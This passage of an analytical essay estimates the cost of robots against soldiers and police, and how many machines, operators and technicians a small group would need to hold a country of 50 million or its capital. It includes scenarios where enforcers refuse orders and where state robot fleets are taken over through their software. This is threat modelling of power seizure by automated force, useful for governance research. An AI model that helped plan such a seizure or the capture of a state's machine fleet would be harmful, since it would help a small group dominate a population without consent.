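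With one machine per operator, the last term alone is $110,000. With two, it falls to $55,000 and the total drops to $88,000, which is less than the cost of a soldier. Beyond about ten machines per operator, adding more saves little on this robot, and a longer service life or a lower price saves more.

Supervision is the largest expense for cheap robots, even when one operator oversees ten of them. A robot at the Guadalupe price would cost about $4,600 per enforcer-year for hardware and upkeep, plus $11,000 for a share of an American operator's time. Free hardware and upkeep would therefore save less than a third of the total, whereas the saving would be more than a third if each operator oversaw twenty robots.

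The same formula gives rough costs for other machines. The prices for the armed ground vehicle and the docked drone, which lands on a charging station between flights, are assumptions not based on contracts. The drone's assumed service life is only two years and its assumed availability is 30%, because constant flying wears small drones out and they spend much of their time charging.

| Machine | Price | One operator for ten machines | One operator for each machine |
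|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, US police price | $300,000 | $44,000 | $143,000 |
| Quadruped, Guadalupe price | $36,000 | $16,000 | $115,000 |
| Humanoid, Unitree average | $23,000 | $14,000 | $113,000 |
| Humanoid, UBTech average | $95,000 | $22,000 | $121,000 |
| Humanoid, Phantom MK-1 | $150,000 | $28,000 | $127,000 |
| Small drone with dock | $40,000 (assumed) | $30,000 | $129,000 |
| Armed ground vehicle | $250,000 (assumed) | $39,000 | $138,000 |

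The five-year service life is optimistic for the cheapest robots, because many of them go to laboratories and hobbyists who never use them for all-night patrols. If the $23,000 humanoid lasted only one year, its cost with one operator for ten machines would rise from $14,000 to about $21,000.

Armed machines may also need closer supervision than patrol robots. Operators of the Phantom MK-1 make the final decision on any use of lethal force, and several robots may face a possible target at once.

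Ten machines per operator is still an assumption about the future for most of these systems. Large military drones need many people each. CBO counts 380 people in a squadron of twelve MQ-9 Reapers, the US Air Force's large armed drones, and 1,020 when support and overhead are included. A squadron of twelve F-16 fighters, which carry pilots, has 420 people, or 1,260 with support and overhead.

Taking the pilot out of the aircraft therefore only slightly reduced the number of people needed per aircraft, although a Reaper can stay in the air much longer than a fighter. The drone squadron costs $220 million a year to run, or about $18 million per aircraft, excluding the price of the drones. A small police drone needs a much smaller organisation behind it. But a ruler who armed a large fleet and had to keep its communications secure might need a larger organisation than you would expect from the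 price of the machines.

### An hour of watching and an hour of policing

The comparison so far treats an hour of a robot's time as equal to an hour of a person's. That may be fair for watching a fence from a fixed post, or may even undervalue the robot, since it does not get tired, but in other work the robot does only part of the job.

Guadalupe still has to pay officers to step in and stop a brawl, even with robot dogs. Its mayor wants to send the robots first to incidents such as brawls, but they are unarmed and let officers see, hear and speak through them, according to heise online. The University of Liverpool's *Robot Dogs at the World Cup* (2026) describes such systems as "not free-roaming robot police officers".

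A simple correction is to calculate how much human work a machine must replace in each hour it operates to justify its cost. The $300,000 quadruped costs 40% as much per hour as an American soldier, so it has to replace at least 24 minutes of a soldier's work each hour. A robot that watches a gate could plausibly do that, but one that patrols a street and calls an officer whenever something happens might not, especially if it also raises false alarms.

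A robot that cannot arrest anyone may also be better compared with Britain's police community support officers, who patrol in uniform but have fewer powers than fully trained officers. According to the Home Office, each cost £28,400 in 2016/17, or about $37,000 at the time, including national insurance and pension contributions. Pay has risen since, but the American quadruped at $44,000 would be little or no cheaper, and a support officer can also talk to a frightened child or take a statement.

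Comparing the cost of finished jobs would be better still. The British interior ministry's *Police costs methodology* (2025) estimates this cost for human police by combining the hours they log on each type of crime with their wages. On average, police wages come to £1,250 for a domestic burglary and £150 for a bicycle theft, not counting stations, vehicles or training. A robot left on a street overnight may prevent a burglary or film the burglar, but it does not interview the victim or make the arrest. Its low hourly cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of solving a burglary with robots.

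US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) still spends more on equipment for its officers than on robots. In the summer of 2026, it forecast spending $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots to inspect dangerous places, according to The Next Web. In the same week, it awarded a $16.7 million contract for 6,000 pairs of gloves that give electric shocks, for officers to wear when they arrest or move people who resist.

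### Expensive soldiers and cheap conscripts

Robot makers charge rich and poor governments broadly similar prices, but the cost of a soldier varies widely between countries. An American soldier costs about $58 per working hour at home and cost about $274 in Afghanistan, on twelve-hour shifts. An Afghan soldier cost about $2 an hour, by an unofficial estimate.

At the Guadalupe price, a quadruped with an American operator for every ten machines has to replace only about eight or nine minutes of an American soldier's work in each hour to be worth its cost. If operators and soldiers in a poor country each cost $4,000 a year, an enforcer-year from the same robots would cost about $5,000. The robot would then have to do 75 minutes of a soldier's work in each hour, so it would cost more than the soldier even if it could do everything the soldier does.

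That conclusion depends on the lower estimate for Afghanistan. If a local soldier or operator costs $19,000 a year with training and equipment, the robot needs to replace only about 21 minutes of work per hour. Cheap robots could then compete with human guards on cost even in poor countries. Robots at American police prices would still be too expensive, because their hardware and upkeep alone cost about $33,000 per enforcer-year.

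Conscripts are even harder to undercut with machines, because a government that forces people to serve can pay them almost nothing. The country loses whatever they would have produced in civilian jobs, but that loss doesn't appear in the military budget. A government short of foreign currency may also find it easier to feed another thousand conscripts than to import a thousand robots.

Robots would save the most money in distant occupations, where most of the spending goes on keeping soldiers supplied. Robots do not need meals or leave, and their operators can stay in their own country, but technicians have to repair them on the spot. If one technician in the field costs $1.2 million a year and looks after ten robots, that adds $120,000 a year to the cost of each robot, roughly doubling it in the worked example. The robot would still cost about $46 per hour on duty, a sixth of the soldier's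 cost, not counting the cost of guarding the technicians.

In rich countries, people have been getting more expensive while robots get cheaper. CBO found that the Pentagon's 2024 budget request set aside nearly three times as much pay and benefits per service member as in 1973, after adjusting for inflation. Unitree's average price for a quadruped robot fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to about 28,000 in 2025. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports a 60% gross margin on the company's core businesses in 2025, so its robots cost well under half their selling price to make. Stronger competition could therefore lower prices even if manufacturing didn't improve.

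Cost per hour also doesn't account for whether soldiers will obey orders. A ruler who expected conscripts to join the crowd might well pay several times as much for robots as for the soldiers they replace.

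## How many machines a country would take

If machines could do half the work of holding a hostile country of 50 million people, it would take about 180,000 of them, which would cost roughly $9 billion to buy. The other half would still take 500,000 human enforcers, and a small group would probably find those people harder to get than the machines.

### The formula

The estimate multiplies the number of enforcers a country requires by two factors from the earlier comparisons of people and machines:

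machines = (population × force density ÷ 1,000) × share of the work machines can do × machines per enforcer replaced

For the invented country at twenty per thousand, the part in brackets comes to one million enforcers. One machine covers the hours of about 2.8 people, so each enforcer replaced takes 0.36 of a machine:

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 180,000 machines

The $50,000 price per machine is an assumption, between what Guadalupe paid for its robot dogs and what UBTech charges for its humanoids. The share of one half is also a guess, within the 35% to 95% range consistent with the Home Office's figures on police hours.

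The results for other densities, and for a country the size of the United States (about 340 million people), are:

| Population and density | Enforcers required | Human enforcers left | Machines | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, 5 per 1,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 | 45,000 | $2.3 billion |
| 50 million, 20 per 1,000 | 1 million | 500,000 | 180,000 | $9 billion |
| 50 million, 50 per 1,000 | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 450,000 | $22.5 billion |
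| 340 million, 5 per 1,000 | 1.7 million | 850,000 | 306,000 | $15.3 billion |
| 340 million, 20 per 1,000 | 6.8 million | 3.4 million | 1.22 million | $61 billion |
| 340 million, 50 per 1,000 | 17 million | 8.5 million | 3.06 million | $153 billion |

The United States has about two million active-duty soldiers and sworn police officers. Even if all of them obeyed, they would fall well short of the 3.4 million needed at twenty per thousand residents.

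In the invented country, 500,000 human enforcers would cost $9.5 billion a year at $19,000 each, the higher of the two Afghan estimates. That is slightly more than the one-off $9 billion price of the machines. The machines would also cost money to run. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to own and operate, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. For 180,000 machines on duty 60% of the time, that is about $17 billion a year at the higher rate and less than $1 billion at the lower one.

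### Support staff, operators and emergencies

Historical force densities include cooks, clerks and mechanics. The factor of 0.36 does not fit their work because it comes from guard posts, where an hour of a machine's presence can replace an hour of a person's. Some support work needs only software. Robots can also carry far more than people. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that the ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade deliver up to 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms) per trip, a load for perhaps eight soldiers. But in Chinese factories, humanoids are "only half as efficient as humans", according to a study by MERICS, a German research institute focused on China.

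These differences could change the total a lot. Suppose 600,000 of the million enforcers do support work, about the same proportion as among the Americans in Iraq. If software alone took over half of that work, the ruler would need only 72,000 machines, to fill half of the other 400,000 jobs. If every machine worked at half a human's pace, the ruler would need 360,000 machines instead of the original 180,000.

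The formula also leaves out the people who run the machines. If one operator supervises ten machines at a time, replacing 500,000 enforcers takes 50,000 operators. With one operator per machine, it takes 500,000, so the ruler needs as many people as before.

Machines also need people to repair them. According to the Modern War Institute, Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions, and a Lithuanian volunteer force has built two-person repair vans for about $36,000 each. If each technician could look after ten machines, 180,000 machines would need 18,000 technicians. Their 9,000 vans would cost only about $324 million, so finding trustworthy technicians would probably be harder than equipping them.

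A fleet sized for routine work would also be too small for an uprising. Only 108,000 of the 180,000 machines are available at any moment, because the rest are charging or under repair. The 500,000 people they replace could work twelve-hour shifts in an emergency, which would put 250,000 on duty at once. Matching that would take about 417,000 machines, more than twice the original estimate. The machines' long hours save labour on year-round work such as watching a fence, but they don't help much with a crowd that gathers for one afternoon.

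### Replacing the machines

If machines last five years, about a fifth of the fleet wears out each year. If rebels, accidents and vandals destroy another fifth, the ruler has to replace 40%, or 72,000 machines a year, at a cost of $3.6 billion. Adding the two rates overstates the need, because a machine destroyed in its second year can't also wear out in its fifth. Allowing for this lowers the figure to about 60,000.

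The assumed loss rate of 20% could easily be too low. The invented country's 15,000 insurgents would destroy 36,000 machines a year if each destroyed one about every five months. If each destroyed one a month, they would destroy 180,000 a year, as many as the entire fleet. A small drone that costs a few hundred dollars can wreck a $50,000 robot, so the exchange would favour the insurgents as long as they could get drones and stay hidden.

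Robots in Ukraine face much worse conditions than most police robots would. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. Even if police robots faced only a fraction of that danger, replacing them would cost more than the original purchase within a few years.

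### What factories make now

Humanoid robots get the most attention, and their numbers are growing quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed worldwide in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). It counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

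Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 shipments worldwide, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The firms may define humanoids differently, since some companies leave out two-armed robots that move on wheels.

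Four-legged robots are more common. CNMRA cites a Chinese industry alliance's estimate that companies shipped about 82,000 of them in 2025, about 65,000 of them in China. Most were consumer models, a category that includes robots for schools and laboratories.

Ukraine is probably the best guide to how fast a state at war can acquire military ground robots. Its industry delivered 2,000 to the front in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the defence minister set a target of ordering 25,000 in the first half of the year. Orders seem to have come more slowly than planned. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) gives a total of over 22,000, and UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million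 in Ground Robots* gives the same total for the first seven months. The United States committed only a little over $115 million to ground robots in 2026, which would buy about 2,300 machines at $50,000 each.

Set against the 72,000 replacements that the invented country would need each year, these figures come to:

| Machines | Number | Compared with 72,000 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, worldwide, 2026 | about 54,000 (projected) | 75% | Entertainment, research and data collection |
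| Quadrupeds, worldwide, 2025 | about 82,000 | 114% | Consumers, education |
| Ground robots ordered by Ukraine, January–July 2026 | over 22,000 | 31% | Carrying supplies |

A country of 50 million would therefore need more humanoids each year than the world ships, or nearly nine-tenths of the quadrupeds it ships, just to keep its fleet the same size. Few of these robots could do the work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. A ruler outside China would also depend on Chinese suppliers, which made at least 95% of humanoids by most counts.

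Factories can make far more robots when there is demand for them. China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids, according to MERICS. Most industrial robots stay in one place and repeat a single task, so they could not patrol. Still, this output shows that a large industrial country can easily make 180,000 complex machines a year.

### Whether these numbers stop a small group

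A sceptic can use these estimates to argue that a few conspirators could not control a country with robots. The conspirators would need several hundred thousand willing people and more machines than anyone has ever assembled for this purpose, and they could hardly hide either.

Money is the weakest part of this argument, because some technology companies spend more than $9 billion on data centres in a single quarter, and most governments of countries with 50 million people could find that sum over a few years. The supply of machines is an obstacle in 2026 but will become a smaller one as factories expand. The human half of the force is the most serious difficulty, because many of its 500,000 enforcers and 50,000 operators might refuse the orders that matter most.

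The sceptic's conclusion therefore depends on machines leaving a lot of work undone. At twenty per thousand, the number of people still needed falls like this as machines take over more:

| Share of work done by machines | Machines | Human enforcers left | Operators, 10 machines each | Operators, 100 machines each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 324,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 |
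| 99% | 356,000 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 10,000 |

Better robots alone would not make the group small. Replacing 99% of human enforcers instead of 90% removes another 90,000 people, but if each operator supervises ten machines, the ruler would still need 99,000 operators. The total falls to about 20,000 people, not counting technicians, only if the machines also need very little supervision. This is still larger than a conspiracy, but a ruler could choose and pay 20,000 people much more carefully than half a million.

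### If most people comply

People who worry about small groups can reply that twenty per thousand is far too high, because most people obey a government without being watched. At the 2.3 per thousand of ordinary American policing, the invented country would need 115,000 enforcers. If half the work were automated, it would need 57,500 people and about 21,000 machines. Judging from Counterpoint's figures, the world's factories now make 21,000 humanoids in about four months.

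This is a good reply for a ruler whom people accept, or at least see no hope of removing. It is much weaker just after a seizure of power, when nobody knows who will obey. People also watch each other when they decide whether to comply, as East Germans did in October 1989. A rebellion in the region of ten million people would alone require 200,000 enforcers at twenty per thousand, more than the whole force that kept the country quiet in normal times.

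Keeping a country quiet may therefore take far fewer machines than putting down a revolt. A ruler who bought only enough for peacetime would risk a large revolt starting before more machines arrived.

### Holding only the capital and key sites

A ruler might also start with a small part of the country. At twenty enforcers per thousand people, the capital's population of four million would require 80,000 enforcers. If half the work were automated, it would require 40,000 people and 14,400 machines. Suppose there were also 200 mines, power stations, ports and factories worth guarding, each with 100 round-the-clock posts that machines could fill. These would take another 33,000 machines. The total of about 48,000 machines is just over a quarter of the fleet for the whole country.

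Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mainly disagree about whether a ruler could stop there. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk. It links the spread of democracy to wars in which states needed masses of willing soldiers, and suggests that mass-produced smart weapons could break this link. States might then be able to make weapons without popular support, ignore large protests and find dissenters cheaply. Control of automated infrastructure might matter more to them than taxes on ordinary workers.

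One commenter replies that winning an occupation is harder than winning a war, and that an occupier can draw little wealth or power from a modern economy unless it persuades people that its rule is legitimate. Another answers that a state with robots could do without the population's work, and would only have to secure the mines and other resources it needed to build more robots. The first commenter responds that "no practical number of AI overseers and robot enforcers" could guarantee the security of those resources against a truly hostile population, unless the ruler was prepared to kill or drive out the people who lived there.

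The commenter's claim is too strong as a general rule. Few people live near a fenced mine in an empty desert, and the coverage model suggests that a modest number of machines with good sensors could watch the land around it. Morocco has held most of Western Sahara, including a large phosphate mine, for decades behind its sand wall. But this partly supports the commenter, because much of the Sahrawi population had fled to camps in Algeria, and Morocco used an enormous force relative to the number of people who remained.

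The objection is much more convincing for a mine beside a city, or for any site that depends on long roads, pipelines and power lines. The Turks held Medina throughout the Arab revolt, but raiders kept cutting the railway that supplied it. A ruler could give each site its own power plant and stores, but this would raise the cost, and some supplies would still have to come from outside.

Another commenter thinks the disagreement depends on how willing a ruler would be to kill or expel people. Earlier campaigns suggest that other factors matter too. Syria's government was willing to do both on a huge scale and still lost the country. Willingness would matter more for a ruler who wanted only the country's resources and needed no local workers.

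Some of the commenters also argue that occupation matters less than it used to, because a state can often get what it wants by destroying an enemy's missiles and factories, as in the recent wars in Ukraine and Iran. That may be true of wars between states, but it does not help someone who wants to rule the country. The first commenter adds that a government can't choose to avoid occupying its own country, because large protests may force it to, and estimates that governments lose such contests 5 to 20% of the time. Governments lost more often in the campaigns Kneece and colleagues studied (14 of 41), but those were all serious conflicts, and most protests never become that serious.

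Critics also dispute the essay's history. One points out that longbowmen, pikemen and guns had ended the dominance of armoured horsemen by about 1500, long before democracy spread. Another argues that ancient Athens gave power to a well-trained class of heavy infantry, and a third adds that it also gave power to the rowers of its warships. If the link between soldiers and democracy was always weak, replacing soldiers with machines might not end democracy by itself, but it would still remove one reason for rulers to care what soldiers think.

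### If the existing forces follow

A group that takes over a government may not have to supply most of the force. The invented country already has 300,000 enforcers, or 6 per thousand people. Suppose 60% of them obey the new ruler and the rest stay at home. The ruler then has 180,000 enforcers and is 120,000 short. About 43,000 machines could fill this gap, as long as they could do 40% of the work.

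At that density, a moderately capable fleet could make up for every enforcer who refused. This is a more realistic danger than an all-robot army, because it needs neither perfect machines nor a fully loyal police force. Soldiers who know that machines would replace them if they refused may also think refusal is pointless, so more of them might obey.

At twenty enforcers per thousand people, the same ruler would be 820,000 enforcers short. Filling that gap would take about 295,000 machines, which would have to do 82% of the work. If machines could do only half the work, the ruler would still be 320,000 enforcers short.

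Forethought describes ways a group could gain control of machines the state has already bought, in which case the group would also not have to buy them. For now, there is little to take over. Ukraine has probably bought more ground robots than any other country, and even there they mostly carry supplies and need human drivers. The risk will grow if governments buy large fleets for legitimate police and military work, because whoever controlled the software could use them.

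### If production keeps growing

Forecasters expect output to rise about tenfold by 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids that year, and TechNode forecasts 500,000. The research firm Omdia thinks shipments of advanced robots could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). If IDC is right, the invented country's fleet would take about four months of the world's humanoid output in 2030. A country the size of the United States would need 490,000 replacements a year, almost all of that year's output.

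Recent forecasts have been too low. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell about 28,000 humanoids that year, and they had almost certainly passed that number by September. The robot maker Unitree plans a factory that could make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*. That factory could build the invented country's fleet of 180,000 machines in less than a year. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Infox.ru reports that Toyota plans to use 400,000 humanoids in its factories, which is more than twice the invented country's fleet.

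In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra asks whether a steady yearly doubling in the number of capable robots would be worth extrapolating, as with solar panels. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production begins. But he doubts that today's humanoids count as the start of such a trend, because a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week when a motor in its elbow wears out. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots.

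Even Lee's slow schedule gives the sceptic only limited support. The invented country's fleet is less than a five-hundredth of 100 million, so the world would have enough robots for it early in that period. The long delay Lee expects would come before the period starts, while engineers are still trying to build a robot as capable and durable as a person. Production growth will make the number of machines less of an obstacle, but a ruler will still need machines that can make arrests.

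### Which inputs decide the dispute

Changing one input at a time shows which matter most. The starting point is the invented country at twenty per thousand, with half the work automated and ten machines per operator. That takes 180,000 machines and 550,000 people, including operators but not technicians.

| Input | Lower value | Machines | People | Higher value | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
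| Enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants | 2.3 | 21,000 | 63,000 | 50 | 450,000 | 1,375,000 |
| Share of work machines can do | 35% | 126,000 | 685,000 | 95% | 342,000 | 145,000 |
| Time each machine is available | 30% | 360,000 | 550,000 | 90% | 120,000 | 550,000 |
| Machines per operator | 1 | 180,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 180,000 | 505,000 |

Availability changes how many machines the ruler has to buy, but not how many people have to cooperate. Price affects neither number. Whether a small group could rule depends far more on force density and the share of work that machines can do than on availability or price. Supervision becomes important once that share is high.

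If density is 2.3 per thousand, machines do 95% of the work and each operator supervises 100 of them, the ruler needs about 39,000 machines and 6,800 people, plus technicians. A few loyal battalions could supply that many people. At twenty per thousand, the ruler would need nearly 60,000 people, even with machines that are just as capable. Engineers can raise the share of work that machines do and the number that one person can supervise, but the density needed depends mainly on how many people resist, which a ruler may not learn until after seizing power.
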